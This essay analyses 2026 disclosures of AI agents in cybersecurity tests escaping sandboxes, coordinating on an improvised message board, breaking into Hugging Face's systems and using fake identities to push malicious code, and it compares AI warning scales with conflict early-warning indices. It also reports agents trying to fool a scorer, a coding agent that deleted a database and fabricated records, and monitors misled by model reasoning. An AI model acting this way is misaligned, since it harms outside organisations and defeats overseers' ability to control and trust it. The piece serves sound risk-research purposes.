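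The economist Timur Kuran had argued two decades earlier that revolutions surprise even well-informed people because those who dislike a government often hide it until enough others protest openly. Suppose that in a group of ten, one person will always protest and two will join once 20% of the group is protesting. The next six need 30%, 40% and so on up to 80%, and the last needs 100%. One person protests and nobody follows. But if one person's requirement falls from 20% to 10%, a change outsiders can't see before the protest begins, that person joins, the next follows, and nine of the ten end up protesting.

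In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents being tested had acted against real people and companies without permission. We can use their accounts to examine how much of the danger was visible beforehand and how much depended on chance.

### The three disclosures

The longest episode took place at OpenAI. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, it began on 8 May, when an agent in training received a task that required internet access, which its environment blocked. The agent tried to get around the block and failed. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a file. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board, and an OpenAI team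 had noticed some of this activity.

In late June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator-level control of the service. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage, OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, applied fixes and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July.

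Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands launched, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but the reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The review covered little before 7 July and did not examine OpenAI's own response, so the description of the missed signals in May and June relies on the company's account.

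OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left the internet open. In a follow-up, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

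The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, and the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so its agents did not escape from anything. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

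### Which conditions were present

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, devoted its first thematic brief to the OpenAI incident. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that together could cause people to lose control of an AI system: it has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its environment is too permissive to stop it. He says all three came together in a real system that summer.

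IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates the incidents Level 2 on IST's warning scale and finds three further practical conditions common to all of them. The testers had switched off some of the filters that block dangerous activity, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some path to the internet. All three conditions belong to the panel's permissive environment, and a company could check them before every test much more easily than it could check a model's goals.

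The list would also produce many false alarms. Every one of AISI's 122 runs had open internet access and disabled filters, but 112 of them had no unsanctioned action, so someone who knew only that IST's conditions were present could not have told which runs would go wrong. AISI notes that these settings had been common practice among testers. The list is still worth using, since monitoring a test or restricting its internet access takes little effort compared with the harm a breach could do.

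IST also reports, based on OpenAI's first disclosure, that earlier models had encountered the same weakness in the sandbox (the isolated test environment) and given up. If so, the environment had been permissive for some time, and the models had changed. OpenAI says it had trained the model behind most of the activity to be highly persistent. The earlier failures were near misses, and a record of them could have revealed the weakness before any model was able to exploit it, when there were no successful breaches to record.

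Another condition, the presence of tasks that no model had ever solved, was measurable in advance. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among ExploitGym's 898, and some of them may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of the difference may arise because agents spend longer on hard tasks, since OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

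Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats the breach mainly as a failure of model alignment and neglects corporate oversight. IST's conditions support their objection, since the organisations running the tests chose or overlooked all three. But the choice of model mattered too. In AISI's exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models did so in none of 44. The numbers are small and some runs influenced others, so the exact rates mean little. Still, an early warning system would need to monitor both how models differ in behaviour and how companies secure their tests, including whether they leave open a path to the internet.

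### How accidental were the triggers?

The events that started the breaches look as arbitrary as the one in Sidi Bouzid. In four of Anthropic's runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack happened to share its name with a real website. At OpenAI, one agent that couldn't solve its task started the message board that hundreds of others later used. METR notes that a different board, which agents had set up about five hours earlier, got far less use. Nobody could reasonably have been expected to predict either event.

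OpenAI removed one trigger on 5 and 6 July by shutting off the agents' route to the internet, but by 8 July the agents had found another route. The capable models, the unsolved tasks and the shared service all remained. OpenAI also says that some of the agents active in July had been trained while the earlier message board was in use, and that training had rewarded some improvised communication between agents. One episode therefore made the next more likely, as happens in war. This is probably not true of most incidents the Loss of Control Observatory collects.

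AI researchers can also test how much of an incident depended on chance. Anthropic restarted its models from points within the recorded runs to see what else they might have done. Its internal research model had originally stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, but in most of the reruns it continued. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

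Reruns also help with a version of Kuran's problem, which is that what someone can observe is poor evidence of what would happen if circumstances changed slightly. In July, Anthropic concluded from Claude's written reasoning that the model had mistaken real targets for part of a simulation, and it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It later withdrew that reading. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly went on attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Kuran's citizens hide their views out of fear, but a language model need not be hiding anything for the same problem to arise.

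### Who had predicted this?

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls the reviewers' findings "exactly what has been predicted". Ajeya Cotra, one of those reviewers, wrote that she had been very wrong about five things when she began, including how many agents took part and what they were trying to do. Both can be right, because people had predicted that agents would cheat and evade controls, which is much less specific than predicting a message board with 1,200 users.

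The fairest test is what people said beforehand. Shortly before the breach, the UN panel's preliminary report warned that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control, as Rudaw reported. That warning was reasonable but too general for any event to prove wrong. IST's framework of February 2026 was more specific. It listed behaviours to watch for, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and both occurred. IST had also run exercises in 2025, based on a crisis at an AI company, which correctly identified a weak point: monitoring and response lagged behind what models could do. The list of behaviours is less impressive as a prediction, because it has at least seven entries and most serious incidents would match one of them.

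The organisations running the tests had the best information, and all three were surprised. AISI did not anticipate the extent or severity of what its agents did. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, but it did not foresee the incidents from its pre-release tests. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

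OpenAI attributes the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. "Unexpected" is fair, but "rare" is hard to accept, because each of these conditions was common and they were bound to occur together eventually. Unsolved tasks made up more than a fifth of the test, OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence, and agents had first exchanged messages two months earlier.

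OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could, with hindsight, have led to an earlier response. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Judging the decision not to stop the test requires knowing how many similar alerts had not been followed by an attack. The same problem affects a comparison in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), where a former head of the US cybersecurity agency recalls the warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. People remember those warnings because disaster followed, so the four cases don't show how often similar warnings are followed by no disaster.

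A pause on 27 June might have been justified even without that information. Stopping one test for a few days causes little disruption, and by the break-even rule from conflict prevention, a response that causes little disruption can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Staff would have had to recognise a group of agents working around their limits as a danger, but not to foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

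### What repetition does to a small risk

Anthropic's six affected runs were a tiny share of the 141,006 it reviewed. But a small risk adds up over many attempts. If each run has a probability *p* of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 6/141,006, or about one in 23,500, the chance is about 4% in 1,000 runs, 50% in roughly 16,000 and 99% in 100,000.

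The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that all of them have the same faulty setup, and both assumptions are doubtful. Four of the six runs shared the same coincidence of names, so counting three incidents is more accurate. The table shows how much the result depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | Rate | Chance in 1,000 runs | Chance in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
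| Anthropic's first review, six runs | 1 in 23,500 | 4% | 99% |
| Anthropic's first review, three incidents | 1 in 47,000 | 2% | 88% |
| Anthropic's wider search, seven runs in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million | 0.0015% | 0.15% |
| AISI, ten runs in 122 | 1 in 12 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

For the same average rate, clustering reduces the chance of any breach because the affected runs bunch together, with longer gaps between them. A shared fault can have a much larger effect. Suppose that one testing organisation in ten has a serious misconfiguration and the others have none, and that the average rate across all of them is still one breach in 23,500 runs. An organisation that doesn't know which group it belongs to has about a 10% chance of a breach in 100,000 runs, compared with 99% if every organisation had the average rate. More runs would hardly raise the 10% figure, because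 the main uncertainty is whether the organisation has the fault.

A cluster of failures can be far worse than a single one. In the attack on Hugging Face, 700 agents shared tools and information, and together achieved things that METR judges they could not have managed alone. At AISI too, agents left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Clustering therefore makes breaches less frequent but larger, which is one way AI losses could become heavy-tailed.

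The rates in the table vary widely mostly because conditions differed. Many of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with cybersecurity, while AISI's agents had a hard task, an open internet connection and no filters. Even the first review may mix different conditions, because Anthropic selected runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and some of these may not have had an open path. If only a tenth had one, the rate in those runs would be ten times higher, and 1,000 of them would have a 35% chance of producing a breach. With only three incidents, statistical uncertainty alone would also allow the chance of a breach in 100,000 runs to be anywhere from about 36% to more than 99%.

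### When the date matters less

When a breach needs only one failure, repeated runs make its exact date fairly unimportant. At one incident per 47,000 runs, a company carrying out 1,000 runs a day would wait 47 days on average, and one carrying out 10,000 a day would wait less than five. Nobody could predict which run would go wrong, but a manager who knew the rate would not need to know. It would be more useful to predict whether someone will find the fault before enough runs accumulate to make a breach likely. At Anthropic, the earliest known incident was in January, and the company did not discover any of the incidents until late July.

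A company testing AI agents may repeat nearly the same situation thousands of times in a day. Forecasters of revolutions seldom have this advantage. Triggers for revolutions are also common, as the two Tunisian vendors show, but each occurs in a different situation, and the government can respond before the next one.

A catastrophe would probably require several safeguards to fail together, and a large number of attempts is much less certain to produce that than to produce a single failure. Suppose there are three safeguards and each fails in one run in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one run in a billion, and the chance of this happening in 100,000 runs is only 0.01%. Now suppose each safeguard is just as reliable, but one failure in 100 of the first also disables the other two. All three then fail together about once in 100,000 runs, and the chance of this happening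 in 100,000 runs rises to 63%.

Anthropic found an example of such dependence when it tested new monitors after the incidents. These monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the faulty reasoning that accompanied the model's harmful actions also misled the monitors into treating everything as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did better, reliably catching the behaviour in tests, and OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its products could reduce its model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

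Safeguards also don't have to break at the same moment to be broken together, because each can stay broken until someone repairs it. Suppose three safeguards each break independently in one run in 1,000. If each repair takes ten runs, all three are broken together about a millionth of the time. If repairs take 1,000 runs, each safeguard is broken half the time, and all three are broken together about an eighth of the time. OpenAI's agents saved credentials and tools that others used days later, so what agents gained during a brief lapse in one control could remain useful long afterwards.

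People outside the companies limited some of the damage in 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and a human volunteer rejected the malicious code from AISI's agent. They helped partly because they had not made the same mistakes as the testers. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

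The panel's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control. That seems right, because the breaches show that agents will find a single weakness if they make enough attempts under bad conditions, but not how often a whole set of safeguards would fail together. Companies could begin to measure that by disabling one safeguard at a time in a sealed test, checking whether the others still work, and recording how long staff take to notice.

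## A warning scale for loss of control compared with conflict risk indices

Forecasters can estimate how prone a country is to war even when they cannot predict when one will start. The European Union's conflict early warning system starts from such estimates, and in February 2026 IST proposed a scale meant to serve a similar purpose for loss of control. The EU's researchers have tested their index against later conflicts, but IST's report contains no comparable test, and its rating of the summer's agent breaches shows how much a rating can depend on the wording of the criteria.

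### How the EU ranks countries

The Global Conflict Risk Index estimates the risk of violent conflict inside each of about 140 countries over the next four years, but not when the violence would start. Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues (*The Global Conflict Risk Index 2022*, 2022) built it from 22 variables, including repression, corruption, income per head, child mortality, droughts, and recent fighting at home and in neighbouring countries. Most of these are structural conditions. A country counts as in conflict in any year when a conflict inside it kills at least 25 people.

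A logistic regression turns the variables into a probability:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₂₂*x*₂₂.

Here *p* is the probability of conflict, each *x* is a variable, and each *b* is a weight fitted to data since 1991. The result depends on all the variables together, so a country with one alarming value can still have a low risk if the others are reassuring.

A separate model estimates how deadly a conflict would be. The Joint Research Centre's *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning* defines the total score as the probability of conflict multiplied by this intensity. The 2022 version puts intensity on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 10. If the multiplication uses that scale, a country with a 90% chance of a conflict rated 3 scores 2.7 and one with a 20% chance of a conflict rated 8 scores 1.6, even though the second country could easily have the higher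 expected death toll. An AI index built this way would understate rare disasters.

To test the index, Schvitz and colleagues trained it on data from 1991 to 2016 and compared its estimates with what happened from 2017 to 2020. The AUC was 0.959, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, so countries ranked as higher risk suffer more conflict.

But much of this accuracy comes from the persistence of conflict. The test counted wars already under way, and past and current fighting were by far the strongest predictors. A model can therefore score well overall and still fail in peaceful countries, as Mueller and Rauh's history model did. The figure of 0.959 may also be slightly too high. Schvitz and colleagues improved their results by projecting 12 of the variables forward, but they appear to have chosen each country's projection method by checking which worked best in 2017 to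 2020, the same years they used for the test.

The choice of indicators mattered more than their number. A version with 11 variables did almost exactly as well as one with 21. Unemployment and income inequality were among the 11, although both had predicted conflict poorly on their own. Designers of an AI index should therefore test indicators together as well as individually.

### From a ranking to a list of priorities

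Under the European Commission's *Updated toolset for EU Conflict Analysis and Conflict Early Warning* (2023), officials combine the ranking with intelligence assessments, data on recent violence and horizon scanning, a search for trouble that may arise in the coming months. They propose up to 20 countries or regions where the risk is substantial and the EU has both interests and some chance of helping. Senior officials approve no more than ten, and departments can request up to five more during the year.

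Analysts then study each priority. If the danger is latent, they assess structural risks in ten fields, such as the rule of law and relations between social groups. If it is acute, they examine the people involved, the causes and the likely scenarios. The EU's delegations turn the results into action plans.

Bressan (2024), in *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace*, considers this system a good example of combining data with judgement. She credits horizon scanning with detecting the danger in Sudan about six months before violence escalated in April 2023. But she finds the statistical part poor at predicting outbreaks in countries that have had little violence in or near them, and she calls weak follow-up the system's greatest shortcoming. In Burkina Faso, for instance, the EU made no serious preventive effort before 2015 and increased its investment only from 2016.

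Outsiders cannot check whether the analysts' review improves on the ranking, because the EU does not publish its list of priority countries. Even if published, the list would be hard to use as evidence, because it reflects the EU's interests and influence, and officials may leave out a country they consider at risk. An AI warning body could avoid this problem by recording its risk rating before anyone discusses how to respond.

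### IST's seven indicators

American intelligence agencies developed a method called indications and warning during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. An indicator is a behaviour or condition to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. Troops massing at a border would be an indicator, and a satellite photograph of them would be an indication. Agreeing on a list of indicators beforehand allows officials to prepare a response to each one.

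IST drew up its list with the help of four closed meetings between April and October 2025, attended by AI companies, researchers and policy experts, along with interviews and two crisis exercises. The seven indicators are:

- Scheming: the system covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned.
- Manipulation: it exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- Deception: it systematically creates false beliefs, by misstatement or omission.
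- Self-preservation: it tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: it obtains access, tools or help beyond its limits.
- Goal misgeneralisation: it competently pursues a wrong goal that looked right in training.
- Model and behaviour drift: it gradually loses its alignment during use.

According to IST, all seven indicators had already appeared somewhere by February 2026. Some of the categories are very broad, which makes this less alarming. IST counts AI-written code with security flaws as goal misgeneralisation, reasoning that the models learned to complete code rather than to make it secure. It cites an analysis that found such flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files. An indicator that common gives little warning unless someone tracks how its frequency or severity changes.

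IST sorts the evidence into six levels. The table shortens its conditions but keeps the way it joins them.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Several research findings pointing to the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use; and/or behaviour that occurs in real use but remains sporadic |
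| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or behaviour becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems able to operate outside their intended limits while actively undermining safety mechanisms |
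| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective, and harm at scale; and/or a system that has pursued misaligned goals autonomously, with effects cascading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

### Does Level 2 fit the summer's incidents?

The February report did not give a current level. On 6 August, IST rated the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2. It reasoned that the behaviour had moved from tests into real systems, and that all the incidents shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

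IST's own analysis of the UK case suggests a higher level. It finds that the agent acquired resources without authorisation, deceived people with invented identities and tried to manipulate a volunteer. These are three indicators in a single case, which meets one of the conditions for Level 4.

A rater could defend Level 2 by stressing that the breaches were rare and that all of them began in tests with some safeguards switched off. The same facts could even support Level 1 if the rating depends on where the agents were running rather than whom they affected.

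Level 3's description fits better. IST found both unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation in the OpenAI case, and one condition for Level 3 is two indicators in the same system or context. Similar incidents at three organisations also look like a consistent pattern. After IST made its rating, METR's reviewers reported that hundreds of agents had worked together, which is evidence of the coordination that Level 3 mentions.

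The UK case reaches Level 4 if any one of the level's first four conditions is enough, but not if all four are necessary, since AISI found no evidence of harm and the incidents were not widespread. IST separates the conditions with semicolons, with no "and" or "or", so it is unclear which reading is right. The equivalent list for Level 5 contains an "and", which suggests that IST left it out of Level 4 deliberately, but the summary at the front of the same report omits it from Level 5 as well.

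The count of three indicators is also open to question. Using a false identity to pressure someone is a single act, but it counts twice because IST's definitions of deception and manipulation overlap. Schvitz and colleagues faced a related problem with two nearly identical measures of democracy and removed one. If deception and manipulation counted as one indicator, the UK case would have two, which is enough for Level 3.

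An older case shows how much the readings can differ. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database and invented more than 4,000 user records to hide what it had done. IST links the deletion to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and the loss of the data was a measurable harm. If any one condition is enough for Level 4, AI had reached that level before IST published the scale. Yet IST also calls the event isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like Level 2.

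Level 3 seems the best match for the summer's incidents under the published criteria. Level 2 may still be a fair judgement of how serious they were, but it does not follow from those criteria. The levels are hard to assign partly because the same table rates both individual incidents, for example by whether a single case shows three indicators, and the state of AI in general, for example by whether incidents are widespread. Separate ratings would make both easier to assign.

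### Why "and/or" matters

Suppose a level has five conditions. Raters wrongly judge each condition to be met 10% of the time when there is no real danger, and correctly judge each to be met 80% of the time when there is. If the five judgements are independent, the rates of false alarms and missed dangers depend heavily on how many of the conditions the level requires.

| Conditions required | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real danger |
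|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 99.97% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

Strictly, "and/or" means any one condition is enough, but IST does not appear to have applied it that way in August. Requiring at least three conditions would be a better starting point. This rule would perform worse in practice than in the table, because one act can satisfy several conditions at once, so the judgements would not be independent. The EU's index goes further by giving each variable its own weight, but estimating the weights requires many past cases of the outcome, and there are none for loss of control.

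### Behaviour and structure

All seven of IST's indicators are AI systems' behaviours or changes in them, whereas the EU's index consists mostly of conditions that exist before fighting starts. Stix and colleagues offer a way to describe such conditions for AI. They observe that researchers have not agreed which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or at what level each becomes dangerous. A company can still check where it uses a system and what it lets the system do.

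The framework covers deployment context (the task and its setting), affordances (the resources and opportunities available to the system, such as internet access) and permissions (what its developers allow it to do with them). An AI that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less risk than one that helps to select targets. An agent may be able to read a social media site but not have permission to post on it.

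Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an advanced system has, or could obtain, enough capability, access and authority to cause loss of control once a catalyst, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, sets it off. Conflict researchers draw the same distinction between conditions and triggers. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of Stix and colleagues' report, describes two routes to a state of vulnerability. People may grant the access deliberately, perhaps because they underestimate the risk, or the system may gain it by exploiting weaknesses.

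Stix and colleagues expect society to become vulnerable eventually, and they think loss of control would then probably follow, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. But the total risk can stay small if the yearly risk falls fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one event in a century is 63%. If safeguards halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total chance stays below about 2%. Stix and colleagues accept that strong safeguards might contain the danger indefinitely, though they expect commercial and strategic pressure to keep expanding what AI systems are allowed to do.

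Structural indicators could show whether the risk is rising or falling. Some candidates follow directly from this framework, and others from the conditions the summer's breaches shared.

| Condition | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Share of agents that can spend money, change live systems or open accounts without human approval |
| Deployment setting | Share of agents' work in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research |
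| Monitoring coverage | Share of runs that someone monitors live, and the time staff take to notice a planted fault |
| Dependence on AI | How long an organisation could keep operating with its AI systems switched off |

All the behavioural indicators should be read alongside monitoring coverage, because a company that reports few indications may have well-behaved agents or may barely monitor them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. An organisation's dependence on a system also matters, because managers will hesitate to switch off a system that the organisation cannot work without, even when they can.

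A behavioural scale alone could move in the wrong direction. A simple measure of danger is

risk per run = chance of a forbidden attempt × share of runs with enough access for it to succeed × share of attempts that monitoring misses.

Suppose that an agent makes a forbidden attempt in one run in 1,000, that 10% of runs have enough access for the attempt to succeed, and that monitoring misses half of the attempts. The risk of an undetected, successful attempt is then one in 20,000 runs. The company then releases a model that misbehaves half as often, and trusts it enough to give that access to 40% of runs. If monitoring still misses half of the attempts, the risk doubles to one in 10,000 runs, even though a count of bad behaviour alone would show an improvement.

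According to the Civil Protection Knowledge Network, the EU now shows its structural index and a short-term conflict forecast on the same public portal. Organisations monitoring AI could similarly publish a slow-moving index of access and dependence alongside frequent reports on behaviour.

### How to validate a warning scale

IST published its criteria before the summer's incidents, so it cannot have written them to fit those incidents. It would now need to clarify what counts as a single case, how many conditions a level requires, and whether "production" refers to the agent or to its victim. It would also need to set a time after which old incidents stop counting. Level 1 requires that indications occur only in research or tests, so without a time limit, one incident in real use rules it out permanently. The EU's index includes the number of years since a country's last conflict, which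 lets the estimated risk fall during a long peace.

Raters outside IST could then apply the revised scale to the same incident reports, without seeing IST's ratings or one another's. Poor agreement would show that the ratings depend on who makes them, though raters could also agree and be wrong. A plausible target is a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.70, which two people reached when scoring posts for the Loss of Control Observatory.

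The hardest test for a warning scale is whether more harm follows higher ratings. A single worldwide rating that changes every few years would never supply enough data to check this. The EU can compare well over 100 countries every year, and an AI scale would have to rate many companies or deployments separately. Suppose 2% of the deployments rated low have a serious incident in the next quarter, compared with 6% of those rated high. Researchers would need about 370 ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 deployments rated every quarter and split evenly between the groups, that would take nearly two years. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because repeated ratings of the same deployment are not independent.

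A test of the scale should count only harm that happens after the rating. Level 4 already requires measurable harm, so a test that included earlier harm would succeed automatically. The scale should also beat a persistence baseline. Researchers would have to record how each company responded, since a high rating that led to effective action could look like a false alarm.

Even a successful test would mostly concern small incidents. Stix and colleagues say it is an open question which indicators mark a minor incident as a warning of something worse. Several years of ratings might begin to answer that question for moderate harms, but Level 5 would remain untested.

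### Objections

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. IST describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert behaviour was less common when models were aware of an evaluation. Fewer indications in tests could therefore mean that models had improved, or only that they had become better at detecting tests. For this reason, Apollo Research called in May 2026 for evaluators to have deeper access to models' internal workings. Structural indicators, such as an agent's permissions, also help because they are the same whether or not the agent detects a test. They are less reliable for a system that can change its own permissions or persuade people to extend them, and Stix and colleagues consider both plausible for future systems.

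Developers may also train AI models to score well on the indicators without making them safer. A government has little to gain from lowering its score on the EU's index, but an AI company could lose customers over a bad rating. The company might therefore train its models until the monitored signs of deception disappeared, without removing the deception. IST cites experiments in which safety training sometimes taught models to hide unsafe behaviour more effectively. Keeping some tests secret would make it harder to train models to pass them, but outsiders could not then check the results, just as they cannot check the EU's unpublished priorities. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the criteria and past results but keep current test questions private.

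A list of known warning signs may miss a new kind of failure, and IST acknowledges that "unknown unknowns" dominate this risk. The EU's index has a similar limitation: it covers only conflict within countries, so it could not have warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Bressan recommends scenario exercises, with people of differing views, to look for dangers that the models do not capture. Limiting an AI agent's access also helps, because it does not depend on predicting the cause of a failure. Whether an agent is misaligned, faulty or following a malicious instruction, it cannot directly empty a bank account it has no access to, though it might still persuade a person to do so.

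Events may also move faster than any review. IST issued its rating three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that had lasted only a few days. IST warned in its February report that by Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in wide use, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. A warning scale is better suited to slower decisions, such as how much access to give the next generation of agents.

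Emergencies need rules that take effect without a meeting. Bressan points to humanitarian agencies, which agree in advance what they will do when a forecast reaches a set threshold and set aside the money to do it. IST's table describes each level but doesn't specify what to do when it is reached. An AI company could add its own actions. For example, if a deployment reached Level 3, the company could automatically cut off outside access for every agent in it until staff had reviewed each agent's permissions.

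## Anthropic's restricted release and training delay as warnings that change the outcome

If people act on a warning and no disaster follows, either the warning was wrong or the action worked, and we cannot tell which from the outcome alone. Anthropic acted on warnings twice in 2026. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and in November it delayed training its next model. To judge whether either step prevented harm, we need evidence about what would have happened otherwise.

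### Why a good forecaster can look alarmist

Suppose that a forecaster issues 100 warnings, each giving a 30% chance of disaster, and that 30 disasters would indeed follow if nobody acted. People act on all 100 warnings and halve the risk, so only 15 disasters follow. The forecaster now appears to have exaggerated twofold. More generally,

share of warnings followed by disaster = *p* × (1 − *a* × *e*),

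where *p* is the risk without action, *a* is the share of warnings that people act on, and *e* is the share of the risk that their action removes. A true risk of 15% combined with useless action would produce the same record as a true risk of 30% combined with action that halves it.

Standard scores penalise the good forecaster. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the disaster happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The forecaster who said 30% scores 0.150, while a rival who said 15% every time would score 0.1275. But if people act only on warnings of 20% or more, nobody would have acted on the rival's forecasts, and 30 disasters would have followed.

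In that situation, no single published number can be right. A forecast of 30% prompts action that lowers the risk to 15%, while a forecast of 15% prompts no action and leaves the risk at 30%. The forecaster can instead publish two numbers, 30% if nobody acts and 15% if people do.

Comparing heeded and ignored warnings would help show whether acting on them works if people chose at random which ones to act on. With about 120 warnings in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the predicted harm followed 30% of ignored warnings and 15% of heeded ones. In practice, people act on the cases that look worst. If the heeded warnings concerned a risk of 40%, which action halved, and the ignored ones a risk of 20%, the harm would occur at the same rate in both groups and the action would appear to have had no effect.

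### Macedonia and Rwanda

In late 1992, with war under way in Croatia and Bosnia, Macedonia's president asked the United Nations for observers. The UN sent a force that grew to about 1,000 troops. This was the first time it had sent peacekeepers to a country where no fighting had started. The troops patrolled the northern and western borders until early 1999, when China vetoed an extension. No war broke out in Macedonia during those six years.

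People still disagree about how much credit the force deserves. Serbia was busy elsewhere and may never have intended to attack, and 1,000 lightly armed soldiers could not have stopped an invasion. In 2001, two years after the troops left, ethnic Albanian insurgents fought the government for several months. This is weak evidence that the force had been keeping the peace, because the Kosovo war of 1999 had by then brought refugees, weapons and experienced fighters to the region. Better evidence comes from a border dispute in 1994, when soldiers from the two sides confronted each other over a hill and the UN force helped to negotiate a withdrawal, though nobody can say whether the confrontation would otherwise have led to war.

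Rwanda shows the opposite failure. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, cabled New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi. He planned to seize the weapons, and UN headquarters told him not to. The genocide began in April and killed at least half a million people.

Few people now doubt Dallaire's warning, partly because nobody acted on it in time. If a forecaster gives 100 warnings, each about a disaster with a 30% chance of happening, people might heed half of them. If acting halves the risk, about 15 disasters would follow the ignored warnings and 7 or 8 would follow the heeded ones. People would then have ignored two-thirds of the warnings that were followed by disaster, although they ignored only half of all the warnings. Famous warnings therefore make decision-makers look less responsive than they are.

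Even so, the failure to respond is common enough to have a name, the warning-response gap. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, gives several reasons for it: officials want more certainty before they act, existing crises take up their attention, many have no agreed trigger for a response, and some lack people and equipment they could send quickly. The paper also cites an International Monetary Fund paper which found that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict. Such figures depend on an assumption about how many wars would have happened without prevention, which is what people dispute about Macedonia.

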